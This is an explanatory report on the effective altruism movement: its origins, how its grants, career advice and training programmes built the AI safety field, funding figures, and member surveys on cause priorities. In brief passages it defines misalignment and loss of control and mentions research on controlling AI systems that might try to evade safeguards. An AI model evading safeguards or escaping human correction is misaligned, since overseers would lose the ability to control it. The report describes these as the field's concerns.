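# Effective altruism and AI safety: how the movement shaped the field, what its members worry about, and what its critics say

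## What effective altruism is and how it came to care about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It took shape between roughly 2008 and 2012 among Oxford philosophers, charity researchers and readers of a few internet forums. Its members work on global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and, increasingly, the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In *Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the movement, calls it "a project, rather than a set of normative commitments". Members can hold different moral theories, provided they try to work out what benefits others most and act on the answer.

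### The founding idea

The moral argument behind effective altruism is older than the movement. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost anyone would feel bound to wade in, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can relieve extreme suffering abroad at little sacrifice to themselves have the same duty.

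Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, according to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. At that price, a professor who went on living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. In November 2009, Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. In its first year, 64 people joined and together pledged $21 million.

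MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then applied the same reasoning to careers. Their project, 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers that do good and is named after the number of hours in a working life. It started quietly in February 2011. Both groups wanted to pay staff, so they needed to register as a charity under a shared name. Seventeen people voted on the name on 3 December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. Nobody planned a public role for the Centre, but "effective altruism" caught on as the name of the whole movement.

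In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance and could find little good data on charities, had set up GiveWell in 2007 to do the research full time. Its best-known finding is that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. Governments of rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save one life at home. GiveWell later partnered with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership led to Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is the largest EA-linked grantmaker.

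*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction, lists four principles behind all this. Members should take differences of scale seriously, since some charities help a hundred or a thousand times as many people as others for the same money. They should give no extra weight to people who are nearby or similar to themselves. They should stay ready to change their minds, which the movement calls a "scout mindset". They should also accept that money spent on one cause can't be spent on another. The introduction adds that these principles don't justify dishonesty, even for good ends, which is relevant to what happened in 2022.

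### Comparing one cause with another

Most charity evaluators compare organisations that do similar work. Effective altruists also compare whole problems, a practice they call cause prioritisation, and their usual tool is a test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky developed it around 2013, and in 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, gave it a numerical form. As EA Forum's *ITN framework* explains, the three factors multiply, and the units cancel to leave the good that one more person or dollar would do:

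good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three terms are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours came to measure tractability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* puts this share at 1% for a hard problem and somewhere between 10% and 100% for an easy one.

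*Effective altruism in depth* compares pandemics with terrorism. The United States spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and has spent about $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over the past decade. Terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in fifty years, while COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS alone have killed more than 61 million. On those figures, pandemics are about 120 times as large a problem but receive one thirty-fifth as much money. If doubling the budget solved the same share of each problem, an extra dollar would do about 4,000 times as much good against pandemics as against terrorism.

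The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Terrorism may kill so few people partly because governments spend so much on stopping it, in which case past deaths understate the problem. The calculation also compares American budgets with worldwide deaths. Still, when a ratio is in the thousands, even large errors can leave the ranking unchanged, which is much of the method's appeal.

A less obvious weakness of the formula is that it works best when each extra dollar does less good than the one before. If a problem needs a critical mass of work before anything improves, neglect may be a reason to stay away from it. MacAskill and two colleagues have since proposed a version that handles such cases. *Effective Altruism*, an explainer on the blog Thing of Things, describes the formula as an equation that members rarely try to solve, though it shapes how they think.

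In 2016 the staff of 80,000 Hours scored ten problem areas on a scale where two points meant a tenfold difference. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that risks from AI ranked first and health in developing countries last, with AI rated more than a thousand times as promising. The ranking rested on baseline assumptions that readers could change in an online quiz. Someone who doubts that anything done today can affect the behaviour of future machines will enter a tiny number for how solvable the problem is, which eliminates AI's thousandfold lead.

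### The terms of the debate about AI

One reason AI scored so high is longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority, or the key one. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, made an influential argument for it in 2003. If humanity could one day settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of happy lives, then even delaying that future would be a vast loss. Extinction would be a far greater loss, because none of those lives would ever exist. Anyone who accepts this argument will care a great deal about even slightly reducing existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

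Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. AI safety is the research and policy community mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, although some authors use the term for all work on reducing risks from AI. AI ethics is the community mainly concerned with fairness, accountability and harm from systems already in use. The two communities work on overlapping subjects and have often been at odds.

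### How AI risk entered the movement

Worry about AI came before effective altruism and began among different people. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its founders at first meant to build a friendly, self-improving AI themselves, and only later aimed to reduce the danger from an unfriendly one. The early AI safety community had close ties to transhumanism, the movement for radically improving human bodies and minds, and got much of its money from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

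Bostrom came from the same circles. In 2003 he published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, about a powerful machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which has no reason to spare anything else that matters to people. Two years later he opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first recruits, writes in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's handful of researchers sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. In November 2006 the institute helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there became starting material for LessWrong, the forum of what its readers call the rationality community. In 2008 he spoke at the institute's conference on global catastrophic risks.

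People who worried about AI and people who donated to buy bednets met partly in an office and partly online. Ord, who had helped found Giving What We Can, worked for Bostrom as a senior researcher. He and MacAskill also took part in Felicifia, an internet forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes how at least four communities converged into the movement between 2008 and 2012: Yudkowsky's institute and LessWrong, GiveWell and its funders, Felicifia, and the Oxford groups. Anthis, a teenage member of Felicifia at the time, hesitates to call anyone a founder because dozens of people were working full time on the community before 2012. Jeff Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* gives similar dates. It concludes that there was no movement at the start of 2008 and that there certainly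 was one by March 2012, when Kaufman was asking what to call it.

Readers who replied to Kaufman disagreed about the common story that effective altruism began as a movement against poverty and then "pivoted" to the far future. One recalled that the long-term future was already a major theme at the first EA Summit in 2013, alongside poverty and animal welfare. Another pointed out that MacAskill held longtermist views by 2012 but seemed to have left them out of *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 book for the general public. A third agreed that the concern was there from the beginning but objected to its later dominance in funding and introductory material. All three can be right, because AI risk was present at the start but someone who joined through a popular book on charity might not have heard much about it for years.

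Not everyone at the centre of the movement accepted it. Karnofsky was the most important sceptic, because he would later direct the most money. In an early post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that Yudkowsky's institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. His long critique of the institute in May 2012 became LessWrong's most-upvoted article, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, and the institute's staff posted two replies.

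In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls wondering why hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried about AI. He guessed that the experts had good reasons they had not bothered to write down. One possible reason was the difference between a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, and an agent, which acts by itself. Then he got to know researchers in the field, saw how they received Bostrom's next book, and heard reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he could infer nothing from the experts' silence.

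That removes an objection to worrying about AI but doesn't give a reason to worry, since a silence that carries no information isn't evidence of danger either. Karnofsky added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind. He had also relaxed his general distrust of projects that lacked feedback loops, meaning the chance to try something, see the result and adjust. Work on an AI system that does not yet exist has few feedback loops, unlike the work of GiveWell's top charities. By supporting it, the movement's funders moved away from the kind of evidence that had first made the movement distinctive.

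He was persuaded in part by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had set out in 2009 to write about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into the whole book. It warned that a machine far more capable than people could be humanity's last invention, for good or ill. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public, and that Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk soon gave money to Bostrom's institute, a gift Ough calls the first major funding for work on AI safety.

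Open Philanthropy followed, making AI risk a focus in 2016. Its leaders had designed it to give great weight to the judgement of individual staff, and Karnofsky says his own change of mind was a major factor in the decision. Its 2017 grants included $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Ord then took the wider argument to a general audience in *The Precipice* (March 2020), which discussed AI alongside climate change and man-made pandemics as threats to humanity's future. The book came out during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, and the following year the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord at the United Nations.

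### Growth, the FTX collapse and the recovery

By then the movement had grown from a few hundred people to several thousand. In the first community survey, in 2014, 813 people said they considered themselves members. David Moss, who works on the surveys, estimated that in 2019 there were about 2,300 highly engaged members and between 4,700 and 10,000 in all. Funding grew faster than membership. In the early years many members chose "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. From around 2015 the leading organisations played this down, because billionaires had joined and skilled workers were now harder to find than money.

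One of those billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous example of earning to give. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and his foundation became a significant source of money for EA projects. In 2022 its Future Fund began paying for AI safety work. FTX went bankrupt that November and the Future Fund collapsed with it. Nobody knew what would happen to the projects the fund had started. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

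The damage went beyond money, because Bankman-Fried had been a respected member and, for much of the public, the face of the movement. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, argues that the movement produced him, and points to a 2012 lunch where MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student, whom he went on to advise. That goes too far as a complete explanation. Anthis lists Bankman-Fried among the users of Felicifia, so he was probably reading utilitarian arguments on his own at around the same time. But the movement promoted the career he chose, and it accepted his money and the prestige that came with him. Its written principles against "ends justify the means" reasoning did not lead it to spot the fraud.

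Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers surveyed the community in December 2023 and January 2024 and found that satisfaction with it had declined. Fewer people also took part in the main community survey, with about 3,200 answering its question on gender in 2022 and about 1,900 in 2024. FTX may not be the only cause. *Time* magazine published allegations of sexual harassment and abuse within the community in February 2023, and the number of responses also depends on how widely the organisers advertise the survey.

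By late 2026 the movement's leaders were describing a recovery. "We're on an up right now," Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), citing attendance at a New York conference that October. Robinson has an interest in saying so, and attendance at one conference is thin evidence, but outsiders noticed a return too. *The Economist* put the movement on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea", according to Singer (2026) in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. Opponents agree that the movement is back but dislike the reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced it because it justified the hoarding of wealth.

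Some of the attention came from attacks. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", after a run of public warnings about AI that officials blamed on the movement. The movement's ties to FTX also still draw criticism. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports "considerable uproar" over the decision by Manifund, an EA funding body, to hire Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff. Ellison is a convicted fraudster who ran Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

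### Who belongs

The 2024 EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered, gives the best picture of the membership. Of the respondents, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 75% were white. Their average age was 32.4, five years higher than in 2014. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. A quarter were vegan. Of those who named a university, almost a third had attended one of the world's top 25. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) notes that a profile like this makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch.

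Nobody can say how well these figures describe the whole movement, because there is no membership list to check them against. The organisers suspect that less committed people are less likely to reply, though *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or engaged with the community "however loosely". The movement has no leader, spokesperson or creed that could set a stricter definition of membership, and Robinson's Centre supports it without directing it. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the principles as a participant, whatever cause they choose and however little they give, and on that basis refers to tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Moss's estimate for 2019, which counted people in the community, went no higher than 10,000.

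It is hardest to say who counts as an effective altruist among people who work on AI. Many people now enter AI safety through the field's own training programmes because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a member's defence of the movement, says that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement. Robinson also rejects the idea that EA is just AI safety, and says that global health has received much more money for many years. Some people with long ties to the movement disown the label. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a reputation as a key figure in EA's early days but now distances himself from it, while Torres calls his company "basically an EA organization". Counts of effective altruists in the AI industry will differ widely depending on whether they are based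 on what people call themselves, whom they have worked with or what they believe.

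## How grants, career advice and training built the AI safety field

When Open Philanthropy took up AI risk in 2016, the AI safety profession hardly existed. Universities offered no degree in the subject, and grantmakers couldn't judge applicants by qualifications or past results because almost nobody had any. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a review of the field's donors and charities by Campos and Schiff, describes how funders had to bet on individuals and small teams. Funders also had to pay for the courses, forums and training that an older field would already have had. Members of the movement call this field-building, which means creating a profession on purpose. By 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made $330 million in grants for the field.

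### From a student group to a research job

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an imagined student whose path, according to the paper, approximates a real one. The student is studying computer science at an American university, worries about the ethics of the technology, and joins a student group that reads books like *Superintelligence*. Through the group, the student finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape the future and how to do the most good. Those debates persuade the student to choose a career in reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job at a technology company building large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in the evenings reads safety papers that other forum members post. The student only then notices that the same community increasingly shapes how companies, universities, journalists and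 policymakers think about AI.

A grantmaker can pay for nearly every step on that path. Coefficient Giving invites proposals for student and local groups, training and mentorship, events, shared offices, media, online infrastructure and career advice, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking money in the field. People often take a course after joining a student group. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started in 2022, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 to cover three years. BlueDot also offers a person up to $200,000 to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,000 each, nearly all of them that year.

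Fellowships come next and are much harder to get into. The best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher. A few students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started it as a side project because they thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare them for safety work. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some large companies and government institutes.

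That 80% is MATS's own count, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive who wrote the letter, discloses that his wife works there. A larger problem is that MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so the people it picks are already talented and determined, and many of them might have found safety jobs anyway. Campos and Schiff explain that effective altruists would value a research grant to Alice by the difference between what she discovers and what would have happened without it. Bob might have had the money instead, or ten other teams might have reached the same result. To find out what MATS adds, someone would need to track where the applicants it narrowly rejected ended up.

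A LessWrong essay, *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game*, gives the usual argument for funding training instead of research, which is that someone who brings two equally capable people into the field has doubled their own impact. But the essay calls this a "pyramid scheme argument", because if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

Many recruits end up doing research. Some join independent groups such as FAR.AI, which raised more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and several others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI spends part of the money on its own field-building, to bring in more recruits. Others go into policy or join AI companies, which pay more than charities can. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety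 work at a big AI company.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

Career advice used to direct people towards many different causes. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, while keeping its existing material on other problems online. Its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that the risks are significant and that people have done fairly little to reduce them, two criteria the movement usually uses to compare causes. The article describes AGI as plausible within the next decade, while the version posted on the EA Forum gave a date of 2030.

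Some members objected to how the organisation had made the decision. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a newcomer to the movement, said the change might be justified but expressed concern about the lack of transparency and consultation. It said roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Another critic made the more basic objection that comparing causes was the core of effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours was now "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that organisations have always had to pick some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

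Koehler's reply is weaker for a careers service than for a research charity, where it would settle the matter because the charity has to work on something. Many of the service's readers have not chosen a cause yet, and the first advice they meet will influence their choice. But AI safety does seem short of people. Coefficient said in September 2026 that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. If that's right, one more recruit is very valuable there, even to someone who thinks 80,000 Hours should have asked its readers first.

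### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in grants for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

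Part of the explanation is that Coefficient's leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. They also expect new donors, and want organisations to be ready to use that money well. Berger writes that more capable models had also made safety experiments easier to run by early 2025, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising research directions. Coefficient invited proposals, and its grants for technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

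The grants have also become much larger. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems even if they try to evade safeguards, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four.

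Decisions are quicker as well. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient is on course to spend about six times as much as in 2024, with less checking per grant. That makes sense if the next few years matter far more than later ones, but it also raises the risk of expensive mistakes. Outsiders will struggle to spot them because Coefficient's public database is incomplete. Manifund found that it did not include the grants to Resolution, Redwood or Tsimerman's institute.

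Manifund also estimates what each funder gives. The nine that expect to give most in 2026 are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advises wealthy donors |
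| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss non-profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pools money from over a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | New fund that pools several donors' money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

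Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money on Manifund's full list in 2025 and is forecast to supply about 54% in 2026. Nobody publishes a sound figure for the EA-linked share, which depends on which funders are counted. Coefficient, Longview and the Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund, which began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism) make up 83% of the 2025 total and 65% of the 2026 forecast. Counting every funder except the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences raises those shares to 98% and 85%, though some of the people behind the other funds might reject the EA label. Much of the fall in 2026 comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. By November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

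These shares are rough. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. Coefficient's $409 million includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports other causes, and about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The list leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

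Even so, the field depends on fewer donors than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he has put money into Lightcone Commons.

### Does global health still get more?

Zachary Robinson claimed that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI", eNCA reported in November 2026. The claim is worth checking because so much money is going to AI.

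For most of the movement's history he is right. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) implies that the funder had previously committed a little over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in about a decade. Its AI grants had reached only $330 million by 2023. GiveWell also has many other donors. Its *Metrics Report 2025* shows that individuals and family foundations provided $516 million of the $616 million it raised that year.

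By 2025 the gap had narrowed. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a Giving What We Can memo, Moore (2026) estimates that about half the money moved by effective-giving organisations in 2025 went to global health and about 30% to catastrophic risks, up from 20% in 2024. The gap for AI alone would be somewhat wider, because catastrophic risks also include pandemics. At Coefficient the order had already reversed, with about 50% going to catastrophic risks and 35% to global health. The data behind these estimates are not public.

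Funding for both global health and AI grew sharply in 2026. In July, Coefficient raised its planned giving to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, roughly what it expects to spend on AI. Across the movement, which cause gets more depends on whether one counts promises or grants. If GiveWell's other donors give as much as they did in 2025, new money for its recommendations will total about $1.5 billion, compared with about $1.2 billion for AI from the three funders with the clearest EA links. But GiveWell expects to make around $1 billion in grants, including money from Coefficient, and on that measure AI may be slightly ahead. Counting Coefficient's other global health programmes would shift the balance back towards global health.

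Global health may still get more funding, but Robinson's "much more" is no longer accurate. Even rough equality at Coefficient depends on an increase that Coefficient calls "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Robinson accepts that the movement now emphasizes AI safety more than any other cause, and newcomers probably notice that emphasis first.

### Shared ideas and the risk of uniform thinking

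In a qualitative study, Ahmed and colleagues examine how people in AI safety came to share a way of thinking. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common methods for deciding what is true. They look at four places where members form and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that the community's moral convictions have become hard to separate from its factual claims. Members carry both into companies, universities and policy organisations, and the community survived the loss of the Future Fund's money.

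Some of this influence shows in the field's vocabulary. Campos and Schiff note that words such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, how readily an AI system lets people correct it) became common through Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's. Researchers and policymakers who have never visited LessWrong now use them. The forums also let people publish safety research without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says this freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost them some of its strengths.

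Berger's letter cites Epoch AI's measurements as evidence that AI progress is not slowing. Faster progress is one of Coefficient's reasons for spending more on AI, and some of that money goes to Epoch. This circularity is less worrying because forecasts of AI progress have been tested against events. Berger admits that people who expected AGI soon have predicted recent progress better than he did, and that new models have reached benchmarks faster than most professional forecasters and subject experts expected. People in a close network can share a belief because it turned out to be correct. But a good record of predicting how fast AI improves doesn't show whether advanced AI would escape human control.

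Prizes differ from grants in that the funder chooses the question. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5–20 million to get the leading AI companies to start inspecting one another for security risks. By September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, a smaller project, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Neither sum is large compared with Coefficient's grants, but a prize can attract people who have never applied for a grant.

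Many of the same people also decide who gets money. The evaluators Lightcone Commons announced in 2026 include Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Even Schmidt Sciences, a funder from outside the movement, has Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient, on the advisory board of its AI safety programme. This overlap isn't improper, since a small field has few experts to ask, but a researcher whose ideas these people find unconvincing will have fewer realistic options than there are funders.

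*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. They were more divided on important questions than an outsider might guess. The sample is small, and people can disagree about many things while sharing the assumption that got them into the field. Still, the result counts against the idea that everyone in AI safety believes the same thing.

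A more useful test may be whether researchers check each other's work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. One person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose members believe a mistaken safety claim could be catastrophic.

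Ahmed and colleagues explain convincingly how shared assumptions could spread, but a common culture is not evidence that the assumptions are wrong. Most sciences have their own jargon, conferences and influential insiders. AI safety is unusual in how much it depends on one funder. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to rely less on any single funder, partly to reduce "the risk of groupthink". Global health already has the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies. AI safety has far fewer alternative funders, so the same argument applies more strongly there.

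### A movement led from above

Campos and Schiff see a related problem in who takes part. Early researchers believed AI risk could affect everyone, but they presented it as a set of technical puzzles that only computer scientists could solve, which left most people with nothing to do. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes as social problems from early on, and gave ordinary people ways to help, such as eating less meat or joining a protest. Campos and Schiff argue that AI safety became a movement centred on an elite that tries to reason its way to the best strategy, with a few rich donors and little public support.

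That makes it fragile, as Bankman-Fried's fall showed, and limits the pressure the movement can apply. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an animal rights campaigner with little money who ran hostile advertisements and demonstrations against companies such as Revlon while talking regularly with their staff. They discuss the "radical flank effect", in which more extreme activists make a company or government readier to deal with moderate ones. Researchers still argue about how often this helps and how often it backfires. AI safety had hardly any radical flank when Campos and Schiff were writing, and the protests that did take place drew mostly experts.

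Their chapter reviews other people's research and offers no new data, and they call for interviews and historical studies to test its ideas. An elite movement can also achieve things a mass movement can't. They credit the movement's contacts with getting nearly all the leading AI companies' chief executives to sign a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Some funders have since tried to reach a wider public. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from advanced AI, pays people to make online content about AI safety. But donors still influence how confrontational the movement becomes. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. That policy could exclude some of the tactics that worked for Spira.

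## What members say they worry about

Coefficient Giving now plans to spend about as much on global health as on AI, and the movement's members are almost as evenly divided. The best evidence of their views is the 2024 EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. Julie Pedersen and David Moss analysed the ratings that about 1,850 respondents gave to a list of causes.

Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from one that should get no resources to one that should be the top priority, and they could give several causes the top rating. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Slightly more respondents gave the top rating to AI risks (35%) than to global health and poverty (30%).

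Biosecurity came close behind, though far more respondents called it a near-top priority (47%) than a top one (15%). Animal welfare was more divisive, with 21% calling it a top priority but about 45% rating it below near-top. Respondents were also split on climate change, which 35% placed at or near the top and 38% thought should get few resources or none.

Pedersen and Moss also asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the results, gives the average shares as 36.6% for near-term work to help humans, 35.0% for longtermist causes, 24.3% for near-term work to help animals and 10.0% for everything else. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some people left categories blank.) Respondents disagreed a lot. A few gave everything to a single group of causes,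 and every group got nothing from at least one person.

### The gap between more and less engaged members

Members' priorities differ most clearly by how involved they are in the movement, which predicted priorities better than age, gender, ethnicity or student status did. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term work to help humans. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

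Leaders favoured AI more than ordinary members did. In August 2023, 41 people invited to a private meeting on the movement's future said, on average, that 47% of its resources over the next five years should go to reducing existential risk from AI and 14% to helping people in the near term. In a survey of ordinary members that winter, AI got 23% and global health 30%. The invitees included Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, so their views matter more to grants and career advice than those of 41 ordinary members would. The organisers warned against treating the answers as the views of the whole movement, or as expert advice on dividing up money.

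One possible explanation for the gap is that people change their minds as they spend time in the movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Most of them had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future. Of the respondents who chose the long-term future when they could pick only one cause, 55% had switched at some point, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty.

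The survey's measure of engagement may also favour people who work on AI. Respondents rate themselves, but the description of the highest level mentions leading an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation, so a doctor at an ordinary health charity might choose a lower level despite being just as committed. When a reader raised this objection to the 2022 results, Moss replied that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes. This is a good reply, because taking the pledge doesn't require a job at an EA organisation. But it doesn't show how far the movement's jobs and grants determine who can become highly engaged.

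People who dislike the focus on AI may also leave, or stop answering surveys. The evidence is mixed, and it leaves out people who have already left. In 2024, respondents who gave AI a higher priority were more satisfied with the community, but their priority for AI made little difference to whether they expected to be involved in three years.

### How AI caught up with global health

Global health was clearly ahead in 2015, when the survey first asked about causes. As late as 2019, AI got fewer top-priority ratings than either global poverty or climate change. Ratings of most causes rose from 2015 until 2020. Climate change, mental health and nuclear security have fallen since then, and Ballan notes that only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey added them.

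Some of this change may have occurred because each survey reaches a different set of people. The number of people rating causes fell from around 3,000 in 2022 to around 1,850 in 2024. If people who cared less about AI were more likely to drop out, AI's average rating would have risen without anyone changing their mind. The switching that members reported in 2019 suggests that at least part of the earlier rise came from people changing their minds.

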